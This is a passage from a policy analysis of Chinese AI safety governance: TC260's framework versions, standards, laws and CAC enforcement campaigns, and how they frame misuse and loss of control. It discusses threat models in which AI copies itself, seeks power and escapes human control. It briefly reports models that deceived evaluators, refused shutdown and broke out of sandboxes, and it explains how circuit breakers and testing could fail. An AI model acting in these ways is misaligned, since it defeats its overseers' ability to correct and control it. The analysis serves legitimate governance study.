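| Branch | Entries | Marked words |
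|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Explainability; bias; robustness; stealing and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack | Robustness: "malicious interference" |
| Inherent: data | Illegal collection and use; improper or poisoned content; poor annotation; leaks | Content: "malicious" information. Leaks: "malicious attacks" |
| Inherent: AI systems | Defects and back doors; computing infrastructure; supply chain | Infrastructure: "malicious consumption". Supply chain: "maliciously disrupt" |
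| Application: cyberspace | Harmful content; content that people cannot recognise as AI-made; leaks by careless staff; cyberattacks; flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | Cyberattacks: "abuse", "malicious codes" |
| Application: real world | Economic and social security; crime; dual-use items and technologies | Economic security: "loss of control". Dual-use: "misuse", "abuse" |
| Application: cognition | "Information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them; cognitive warfare | None |
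| Application: ethics | Discrimination; upheaval in the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable | Last entry: "uncontrollable", "seize control" |

"Malicious" appears in six entries. Five are in the inherent branch, where it mostly describes what outsiders do to an AI system or its supply of chips. The translators prefer "abuse" and "misuse" for harm that people do with AI. But a search for "misuse" would miss some of the plainest cases, because neither word appears in the entry on crime, which covers AI that teaches criminal techniques, or in the entry on cognitive warfare, which covers fake news and armies of social media bots.

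TC260 listed the risk of AI seizing control from humans in the ethics group, next to an entry on changing views of employment, fertility and education. This placement suggests that the drafters saw the risk more as a question about the future of society than as an engineering problem.

### How the Framework pairs risks with measures

At the end of version 1.0, a table assigns numbered technical measures to each risk and broader governance measures to each group of risks. For dual-use technologies, such as AI that helps an amateur design a chemical weapon, it lists two technical measures. Providers should limit the service to what the user's situation calls for and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent people from using them to build weapons of mass destruction. The governance measures for the whole application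 branch include grading AI systems by risk and training more safety specialists.

Other pairings of risks and measures make less sense. TC260 prescribes protecting a running model from interference and tampering to counter the abuse of AI in cyberattacks, but a criminal can ask an untampered model to write malware. It prescribes tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture as the measure for AI that goes out of control in finance or energy. The table pairs the advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training with the risks of poisoned data and leaks, but not with the entry on dual-use technologies, where it would help most.

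TC260 also has a weak countermeasure for AI that tries to seize control from humans, which it pairs with emergency management measures for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Such measures could get a power station running again, but they would do little about an AI that had copied itself to servers elsewhere. Some of these mismatches may be numbering mistakes, but there are enough of them that the table is poor evidence of a considered plan for each risk.

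Version 1.0's guidelines for users in key sectors contain more useful advice on keeping control. These users should keep AI under human authorisation, record each time staff overrule it, and be able to return quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, though it gave no figure. This was an early sign that the committee regarded very capable systems as a separate concern, whatever their use.

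### What version 2.0 added

Version 2.0 kept this structure and added a third branch, derivative risks (衍生风险), for the effects of AI on society at large. SESEC is right that this branch was new, though Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as if it already had three. The branch covers job losses, the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, and emotional dependence on chatbots that imitate people. The drafters also worry that reliance on AI will weaken people's ability to learn and do research for themselves. The branch also includes the entry on AI breaking away from human control.

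Jiang introduces the entry on jobs by writing that "AI misuse" could disrupt employment. The passage Jiang quotes describes labour losing value as capital, technology and data gain importance, but does not attribute this to misuse. It would happen even if every employer used AI lawfully and with good intentions.

The drafters also responded to the spread of open-source models, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. The drafters warn that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models", so "malicious" now describes an AI that criminals have made for their own purposes. The only countermeasure proposed is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to the next, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This does not address the danger of malicious models, because a criminal who trains one wants the flaws.

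The next table shows how version 2.0 uses the terms in its passages on weapons and on losing control of AI. The wording comes from the bilingual extracts in the CISS glossary.

| Passage | Chinese | Official English | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk entry on weapons | 知识、能力失控 | loss of control over knowledge and capabilities | Terrorists learning to make weapons |
| Risk entry on self-awareness | 脱离人类控制 | loss of human control | AI that competes with people for control |
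| Governance principle | 防范失控 | prevent loss of control | Threats to human survival and development |
| Emergency response | 人工智能失控事件 | incidents where AI loses control | Any such incident |
| International cooperation | 失控风险; 滥用 | loss-of-control AI risks; misuse | AI out of control, and also AI in weapons work |

The English wording on emergency response, "AI loses control", is an odd translation because it suggests that the AI had control and lost it, as a driver loses control of a car. In the Chinese, the AI has gone out of control, without mention of who was supposed to control it.

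### Weapons knowledge that slips out of control

According to the weapons entry, developers train AI on very broad collections of text that include basic theory relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They may also add retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents before it answers. Without effective management, the entry warns, extremists and terrorists can use the system to acquire this knowledge and then the ability to design, make and use the weapons. Existing control systems would then fail, and threats to peace would grow in every region.

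In this risk, developers and governments lose control of knowledge and of the ability to act on it. They are supposed to guard that knowledge, developers by choosing the training data and governments by restricting access to weapons technology. The model does not have to disobey anyone for this to happen, since it could answer a terrorist's question exactly as it would answer a student's. This is easier to see in Chinese, where the word for the existing restrictions, 管控, shares the character 控 (control) with 失控 (loss of control). "Proliferation" would be a more natural English word for what the drafters describe.

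If a model gives out weapons knowledge after its developer has trained it to refuse, the developer has also lost control of the model. The entry may cover that case, since the Chinese phrase "if [they] cannot effectively manage and control" (如不能有效管控) has no object. But the entry's emphasis is on the data and the retrieval tools.

The "misuse" entry in version 1.0 did not name an actor. Version 2.0 changed the heading to loss of control, but its description names extremists and terrorists, which brings it closer to malicious use. TC260 still uses the older word in version 2.0's measures on international cooperation, where it asks for requirements on AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and similar settings to prevent 滥用 (misuse) of AI systems.

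The drafters may have preferred 失控 because "misuse" blames the user, while saying that knowledge went out of control also raises the question of who failed to guard it. This would suit a document written mainly for developers, providers and regulators. The policy did not change with the wording, since the main measures against weapons were already in version 1.0, when the heading was "misuse".

One of those measures is for developers to select training data strictly and exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A model that wasn't trained on weapons instructions is less likely to reproduce them. But according to the weapons entry, the danger begins with basic theory, and removing all of that theory would also remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering the training data also doesn't help if the model can retrieve the excluded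 documents when a user asks for them.

End-use management, the other main measure, is meant to control who uses the technology and for what. Export controls use the same idea when they require sellers of sensitive equipment to find out where it is going. In 2024 TC260 proposed requirements for "specific users" and "specific scenarios" in general, and in 2025 it specifically mentioned weapons-related settings. Providers of online services can check their customers and watch for suspicious requests, but developers of open-source models mostly cannot, because users run the models on their own machines. Users who have the weights can also remove a model's guardrails.

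### AI that competes with humans for control

The self-awareness entry covers the risk of AI itself getting out of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework says that a sudden future "leap" in AI's intelligence, beyond what people expect, cannot be ruled out. AI might then acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek external power, creating a risk that it would compete with humanity for control.

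Apart from the leap, the same steps appear in version 1.0. The drafters had some reason to allow for a leap, because the past year's progress in AI had already surprised them. In the preface to version 2.0, Jiang reports, they described that progress as "beyond expectation", referring to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to small open-source models that perform well.

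The official English is less cautious than the Chinese. The Chinese puts "self-awareness" (自我意识) in quotation marks in the heading, as if the drafters did not want to commit to it, and does the same with "leap" (跃迁) in the text. The English version CISS prints omits both pairs. It also translates the drafters' hedge, 不排除 ("it cannot be ruled out"), simply as "may", which weakens the link between the hedge and the steps.

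Here humanity (人类) loses control, but the entry does not specify what it loses control of. 控制权 means the right or power to control, and its object could be the AI system or the resources and institutions the system has begun to acquire. Sheehan and Singer also give the loss of control a political meaning, writing that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". That is their inference, since the entry mentions only humans. But an AI that seeks external power would be a rival to a ruling party that means to keep power for itself.

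The measures for this danger include regular testing. Under version 1.0, developers were supposed to run safety tests in simulated environments and report the results. Version 2.0 calls for them to assess specifically whether a model might bring a "potential risk of loss of control". The English text says that developers "will be required" to do so, but the Chinese says only that developers test regularly (开发者定期进行测试). A foreign reader could easily conclude from the English that testing is a legal duty.

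The drafters also want people to be able to intervene. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system when something goes wrong, and one-click control lets an operator stop it or take over at once. Other measures call for early risk assessment, continuous monitoring and an emergency response that keeps incidents from spreading.

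### The new principle and the appendix on trustworthy AI

Version 1.0 had four governance principles: inclusive and prudent regulation, agile responses to risk, combining technology with management, and international openness. Version 2.0 added a fifth, 可信应用、防范失控 ("ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control"). Under it, TC260 promises basic principles for trustworthy AI, covering technical safeguards, value alignment (价值对齐) and cooperation in governance. TC260 also says that people must strictly prevent loss of control that threatens human survival and development.

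Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to Jiang. In his view, the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations, and he counted both AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI among them. Both men were explaining the document to Chinese readers, and Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so they had reason to stress what was new. Version 1.0 had already included advice for users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and for developers to find reliable alignment methods. But these were items in long lists, and in 2025 they became part of a principle for the whole document.

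An appendix sets out the principles for trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, the first concerns loss of control and calls for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. This means a person must be able to overrule the AI, not just monitor it. Such control is different from keeping weapons knowledge away from terrorists, and it makes matters worse if the person with the final say is a terrorist.

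Version 3.0 keeps the appendix, which covers more than how AI behaves. OhmyNews reports that its principles include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A model that follows every instruction could still fail to meet these principles, which look like responses to American pressure on other countries over technology.

### Grading the risks

Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades based on how intelligent the AI is, what people use it for and how widely. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grades are meant to help regulators fit their requirements to the risk, so that a shop's chatbot need not meet the same standard as software that runs a hospital ward.

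Intelligence is the most important factor for the two entries above, because a model that can design weapons or evade its operators would be dangerous even with few users. The other factors draw attention to systems that many people already use for important tasks. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and say that its drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it. That should work for medical software or trading programs, but it is less clear which sector's regulator would grade a general-purpose model for its knowledge of nerve agents.

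OhmyNews lists five-level grading and detailed rules for each industry among the additions in version 3.0. The five-level grading was not new, though the industry rules may be.

### Does the talk of self-awareness make the entry speculative?

Readers who doubt that machines will ever be conscious may dismiss the self-awareness entry as science fiction, and its wording partly deserves this. Researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness, so a developer told to watch for it would not know what to look for. The drafters also do not explain why an AI would need it. A program could buy computing time and copy itself because that helped it finish a task, without being aware of anything.

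The measures are much less speculative than the framework's references to self-awareness. Developers can test whether a model tries to obtain resources or copy itself when it gets the chance. Operators can keep the final decision on important matters, fit a system with a circuit breaker and rehearse for emergencies. These measures would be as useful against a badly designed program as against a conscious one, so TC260 could delete the references to self-awareness without changing any of them.

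A better objection is that the measures might not stop the AI that the entry describes. A one-click switch works on the machine it is connected to, but the AI in the entry has already copied itself. A test works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. TC260 seems to have learned of evidence on both points since it proposed these measures in 2025. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 discusses actual cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. If that account is right, the drafters now have reason to doubt two of their main safeguards, though the cases also make the danger look less speculative.

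### Version 3.0 and the other documents of 2026

The preface to version 3.0 treats the growing power of AI as something happening now, whereas the 2025 entry on self-awareness placed the leap in the future. TC260 writes that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise themselves and improve recursively. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this development could exceed what people can foresee and control (预判和掌控), and calls for attention and vigilance.

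This passage also changes what people might lose control of. It is now the development of the technology as a whole, which could outrun the people meant to direct it even if each model obeyed its users. Xi's July 2026 sentence on loss of control was also about the speed and direction of AI. The preface, which came two months later, mentions four "questions of the times" (时代之问) about AI, probably the ones Xi raised in that speech. The passage's word for control is 掌控 ("to have in one's grasp"), so a search for 失控 ("loss of control") would miss it.

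Despite the stronger warning, the general approach is the same. The principle on preventing loss of control keeps its title, and the risks are still divided into inherent, application and derivative risks, each with a matching chapter of countermeasures. The English table of contents translates 衍生 as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. The framework still classes restrictions on chip supplies as an inherent risk, as OhmyNews points out. Just before listing its principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), much as it did in 2024.

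Most of the new material concerns AI agents and embodied AI, such as robots, which now have separate entries among the application risks. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes this to the fact that agents' actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world, according to a summary by OhmyNews. An agent that misreads an instruction may delete files or send money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

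The appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about two for the principles on trustworthy AI. OhmyNews reports that the appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and for a person to approve high-risk operations. An operator that retires an agent should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff. These steps would also make loss of control easier to notice, since an agent that acts outside its permissions, or keeps running after it is retired, is visibly out of its operator's control.

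Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual", and OhmyNews now draws much the same contrast between version 3.0 and its predecessors. Commentators seem inclined to describe each new version as the practical one. Still, the instructions for agents give an engineer more to act on than a warning about self-awareness does.

Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, reports that a May 2026 policy from the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents. Under the policy, developers should be able to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. Here loss of control means a fault in a working system, a much narrower sense than in either version 2.0 entry. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of frontier models, the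 most capable ones, that break out of sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems.

A binding standard for agents may follow. In July 2026 the national standards administration approved a plan for one called 智能体应用安全基本要求 ("basic safety requirements for the use of agents"), according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national engineering centre for industrial control security. The bulletin calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety and governance, says the same in Outlook India. Approval only starts the drafting, so the standard is not yet binding. TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026, on the safe use of AI applications, seems aimed more at ordinary workplaces than at the most capable models, since two large state banks helped to draft it.

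The day after version 3.0 came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when answering questions about American researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as promising to prevent the "abuse and misuse" of AI and to strengthen safeguards against its "getting out of control". He also mentioned "inherent and secondary risks". Sheehan and Singer had judged version 2.0 to be mainly for domestic readers, partly because the CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, as it later did version 3.0.

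## Laws, service rules and enforcement campaigns

Where Chinese regulators can impose penalties, misuse mostly means deceptive, obscene or politically unacceptable content, or an AI service that operates without completing the required paperwork. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign with 滥用 (misuse) in its name, targeting face-swapping apps, rumours and missing labels on AI-generated content. Binding rules hardly mention 失控 (loss of control), though some of their requirements would help a company deal with a system that acted in unintended ways.

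### A patchwork of laws

China has no single AI statute like the European Union's. In the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, the military law scholar Li Qiang lists the four general laws it uses instead, on cybersecurity, personal information, data security and biosecurity, with State Council regulations and ministry rules beneath them. He says China takes this approach because AI is an enabling technology (赋能技术), so its misuse occurs in whatever field people apply it to.

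Li wrote for a volume about terrorists and criminal gangs, but the enforcement he cites is CAC campaigns on platform algorithms and AI misuse. The company measures he describes concern app vetting, illegal tutorials, training data and labels. He can count all this as action against non-state actors because he defines them to include companies, universities and charities as well as armed groups, so a firm that posts an unlabelled AI video is a non-state actor misusing AI under his definition.

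His list, which he presents as incomplete, does not include the Criminal Law. Making a poison or breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whatever tools are used, so these acts are illegal even though the AI rules do not mention weapons. The AI rules add duties for the companies that build and run the tools.

### Five sets of rules

| Rules | In force since | Conduct forbidden | Main duty | Misuse or control in the wording |
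|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Using synthetic media for illegal content or activity | Label content, check users' identities | "Secure and controllable" safeguards |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Generating banned content | Assess and file the service, act against lawbreaking users | Neither is a defined term |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Maliciously removing or forging labels | Add visible and embedded labels | "Malicious" |
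| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Nothing specific to AI | The state is to improve AI ethics rules and supervision | Neither is applied to AI |
| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | In the draft: encouraging self-harm, manipulating emotions | In the draft: spot users in distress, let a person take over | In the draft: both |

The CAC issued the deep synthesis provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定) with the industry and public security ministries in November 2022. They cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Their first stated purpose is to promote socialist core values, ahead of national security and individual rights. The Carnegie Endowment lists labels, real-name registration and an approval process among the requirements. The provisions also call for technical safeguards that are 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), a phrase most likely used here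 in its cybersecurity sense.

Under the 2023 interim measures, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the user, restrict or end the service, keep records and report the matter. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) also mentions the duty to protect personal information. Penalties come from existing laws where those apply. Otherwise, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply.

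The measures do not apply to AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for months before these rules applied to it. This exemption matters more for loss of control than for misuse by customers, because a model could copy itself or evade its operators in the laboratory, before it has any customers.

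The labelling rules distinguish visible labels, such as a caption on a video, from identifiers embedded in a file. They forbid people to maliciously (恶意) remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. An editor who accidentally strips a label while converting a file has not broken that clause. A provider's duty to add labels does not depend on malice, so a provider can be penalised for an oversight.

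The amended Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI. Li quotes its general requirement to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision (完善人工智能伦理规范，加强风险监测评估和安全监管). These are tasks for the state, so a company cannot violate them. The law's fines, up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, apply to breaches of its ordinary cybersecurity duties. The word 滥用 (misuse or abuse) appears in the law, but it refers to officials who abuse their powers.

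In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services (拟人化互动服务), which are chatbots that imitate a person and keep users company. The draft calls for graded supervision of these services to prevent misuse and loss of control (防止滥用失控). It doesn't specify what might be misused or get out of control beyond the services themselves, and the specific duties are about users' welfare. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. They also could not design a service to control users' minds (控制用户心理), whereas the usual worry is that people will fail to control AI. Because the rules are a draft, their wording is evidence of the drafters' thinking rather than of a legal duty.

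### The tests a generative AI service must pass

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to file it with the CAC first, and the filing requires a security assessment. TC260 explained how to do one in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The state standards authorities turned it into the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The standard is not binding, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A developer could use another method but would then have to persuade the regulator that it was as good.

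The standard has a list of 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to China's image, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets, monopoly |
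| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control |

Most of these describe bad content, regardless of whether anyone wanted it. A chatbot that slanders someone fails the test whether a user tricked it or it made the story up unprompted. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, renders 安全 as "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, although their own English title uses "security". The list also includes political censorship, which neither word suggests. CSET's translation of a related draft standard for training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" there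 includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

For the assessment, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Assessors then draw random samples.

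| What they check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
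| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test limits over-censorship. It includes questions a model should answer about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

Before training, developers must also sample each data source and exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must filter the remaining data using keywords, classification software or spot checks.

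The pass marks are averages, which is a serious weakness where one bad answer could do great harm. If only 50 of a developer's 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points in a typical sample and could still pass comfortably. The refusal test has a similar weakness, because it requires only 20 questions for each risk it covers, or 4% of a bank of 500. A model that answered all 20 and refused everything else would typically score 96%, just above the pass mark.

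The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as "other content" that laws and regulations prohibit, or as harm to people's health, but the developer does not have to include any questions about nerve agents. The tests also cover only what a model writes, not what it does when it can use other software.

Foreign specialists usually note that TC260-003 has one sentence on larger dangers. It asks providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence covers both misuse and loss of control, but the document sets no test or pass mark for it.

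The sentence is not in GB/T 45654-2025, and the standard does not mention deception by a model, self-replication or weapons anywhere, including in its appendices. The drafters probably knew about these dangers. Their names include Pan Xudong and Yang Min, and two researchers with those names at Fudan University, one of the drafting organisations, had reported in December 2024 that some models could copy themselves. The committee may have thought that a standard for routine filings should contain only things an assessor can check, and it already had the Framework as a place for the other dangers. Still, a developer that followed the national standard exactly would have no reason to test for them.

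CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce even the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Developers are supposed to repeat the assessment after important updates, but the standard does not define "important".

### The 2025 campaign against misuse

On 30 April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign called 清朗·整治AI技术滥用. 清朗 ("clear and bright") is the name of its regular series of internet clean-ups, and the rest means "rectify the misuse of AI technology". Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign to Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse* translates the CAC's full list of 13 targets.

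| Phase | Target | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Illegal AI products | Unfiled services, "one-click undressing", cloned voices and faces |
| One | Tutorials and sales | Lessons in face-swapping, voice synthesisers for sale |
| One | Poorly managed training data | Stolen, false or private material |
| One | Weak safeguards | No content review, no regular self-assessment |
| One | Missing labels | AI content that the public may take for real |
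| One | Risks in key fields | "AI prescribing", false answers about investments |
| Two | Rumours | Invented disasters, "malicious interpretations" of policy |
| Two | False information | Doctored images, pseudo-science, AI fortune-telling |
| Two | Pornographic and vulgar content | Sexual images, gore, grotesque monsters |
| Two | Impersonation | Fake celebrities, fraud by fake relatives |
| Two | Paid posting | Fake accounts, automated likes and comments |
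| Two | Products that break the rules | Counterfeit AI apps, sexual chatbots |
| Two | Harm to minors | Addictive apps, unsuitable content |

Eight of the 13 targets concern content, fraud or missing labels, counting the labels and everything in phase two. The two targets on undressing and cloning tools bring the total to ten. The other three concern how companies manage their data, safeguards and specialised services. No target mentions weapons or cyberattacks, although a regulator could use "weak safeguards" against a company whose chatbot wrote malware on request.

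In the CAC's campaign, misuse covers conduct whether or not the user intends harm. The campaign targets fraudsters who clone a grandson's voice, but also companies that forgot to file their models and may have meant no harm. It also covers malfunctions, such as an AI that hallucinates and gives a patient wrong medical advice. According to China Daily (2025), the CAC wanted action against people who use AI to mislead patients and students, but in its own list the CAC attributes the same harm to missing controls in the products.

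CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that by 20 June, in the first phase of the campaign, the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and closed some 3,700 accounts. According to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), Shanghai's regulator claimed on 12 June to have acted against over 820,000 posts, about 2,700 AI agents and more than 1,400 accounts. If both counts used the same method, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the content and three-quarters of the products. These shares don't show that most AI misuse in China happened there, since Shanghai could have been stricter, have more large platforms or have counted more generously.

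The CAC's local offices gave no specific examples of what they had removed, according to the China Media Project, but some companies did. Baidu cited an account that taught people to generate "Chinese-style beauties" to attract followers. Tencent took down undressing apps, unlabelled videos and apparently also videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which China blocks. Foreign AI researchers use "misuse" to mean something very different from telling people how to use a foreign chatbot. The project also found that undressing and face-swapping tools were still easy to get in Chinese on Telegram, a messaging app that Chinese censors can't control.

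### From misuse to "disorder" in 2026

Enforcement against unlabelled AI-generated content continued over the winter. In February 2026 the authorities reported that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

The CAC began a larger, four-month campaign at the end of April 2026. Its title replaced 技术滥用 (misuse of technology) with 应用乱象 (disorder in applications), which better fits the campaign's mix of targets. Misuse became one of 14 targets. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists it as the use of AI for illegal activities, alongside new entries on data poisoning and poor security management of open-source models. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model produces, so the AI is the target of the attack rather than the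 tool.

The official English does not closely reflect the change of title. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes the offences as "misuse of AI", as does the agency's September report on the results. An English reader could conclude that "misuse" was still the official heading, but the Chinese heading used a looser word meaning disorder.

| Official counts | Products, sites and apps | Items of content | Accounts |
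|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, phase one | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| 2026 campaign, phase one | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026 campaign, phase two | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The counts for the first phase of 2026 come from Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, which adds that the CAC removed nine open-source datasets. Compared with the same phase a year earlier, the authorities dealt with four times as many products and six times as much content. These increases are poor evidence that misuse grew as fast, because the 2026 campaign had more targets and a public channel for complaints, and people were making far more AI content.

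The CAC published examples for the second phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). It uses 滥用 for accounts that had reworked the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, giving the heroes new personalities and lurid plots to attract viewers. Other accounts faked disaster scenes, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dances, or published cartoons of pregnant children. The CAC ends by promising to guard against 滥用恶用 (misuse and malicious use), the words Xi had used in Shanghai six weeks earlier. Xi's diplomacy applied those words to terrorists and organised crime, and the CAC also applies them to entertainment such as a comic video about the Monkey King.

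The results mention cyberattack once. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet reports in *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* that the AI company MiniMax identified and blocked users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. The results present this as an example of good company practice, with no figures or target of its own.

Most of the penalties are mild. The platforms dealt with the accounts 依法依约, "according to law and agreement", so some users lost their accounts for breaking a platform's terms of service. For apps and websites whose owners refused to make changes, the CAC lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure, but it does not give the size of any fine.

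### Guidance that the CAC does not publish

These records do not mention weapons, but much of the CAC's work with companies is private, so the omission is only limited evidence that officials did not raise the subject. The CAC says in its September statement that Zhejiang's regulator gave leading platforms individual compliance advice under the heading 一企一策 ("one policy for each company"). Guangdong's regulator held meetings with platforms and pressed several apps individually to correct violations. The CAC does not disclose what the officials asked for. They could have told a developer to test whether its model would help with weapons, or discussed only cartoons.

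The filing system has the same gap. The standard describes how to test a model, but developers submit their results to the regulator rather than the public, so outsiders cannot tell how often a model fails or why. They also would not know if an official asked for tests that are not in the standard. If police or state security officers caught someone using AI to plan an attack, the case would probably not appear in the CAC's count of posts and accounts.

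The counts also don't distinguish between motives. A deleted post may be a joke, a student's unlabelled drawing or part of a fraud. Campaigns show which problems officials wanted to be seen dealing with, and visible content is much easier to count than attacks that safeguards prevented.

### Duties that come closest to loss of control

Ethics review is the best candidate because it can begin before a system reaches the public. General rules issued in 2023 by the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies require universities, institutes and companies to submit certain research to an ethics committee. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some projects, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems (具有高度自主能力的自动化决策系统) for settings with risks to safety or health. A self-driving vehicle would fit that description well, but a general-purpose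 chatbot might not, even if it could copy itself, because its developers aren't building it for a particular dangerous setting.

Trial measures specifically on AI ethics (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法) followed. A May 2026 bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences prints them after notices about officials who broke the Party's rules on extravagance. The editors evidently regarded ethics review as part of the discipline expected of staff, which differs from an engineering check on whether a system stays under control.

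GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to monitor their models, have "model emergency management measures" (模型应急管理措施) and deal promptly with any safety problems they find while the service is running. The remedy is further training, for example with new instructions or reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). An assessor checks the company's documents for the measures and for records of past problems, but the standard does not require anyone to switch off a model or show that staff could do so.

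Other requirements in the standard resemble containment but have a different purpose. Providers must train a model on separate computers from those on which it answers users. The stated reason is to prevent data leaks and improper access, though the separation might also make it harder for a misbehaving model to interfere with its own training. Providers must also check regularly for back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control of the model. Services used in automatic control, medicine or critical infrastructure need protection that matches the risk, but providers choose what protection to use.

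Li also points to the duty to report incidents, which the CAC set out in more detail in its 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The duty covers harm from faulty software as well as from attacks, so a hospital whose AI agent deleted patient records might have to report the deletion even if no one had misused the agent. If a model tried to copy itself in a test and failed, its developer would probably not have to report the attempt, because it caused no damage.

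## Definitions by Chinese policy scholars

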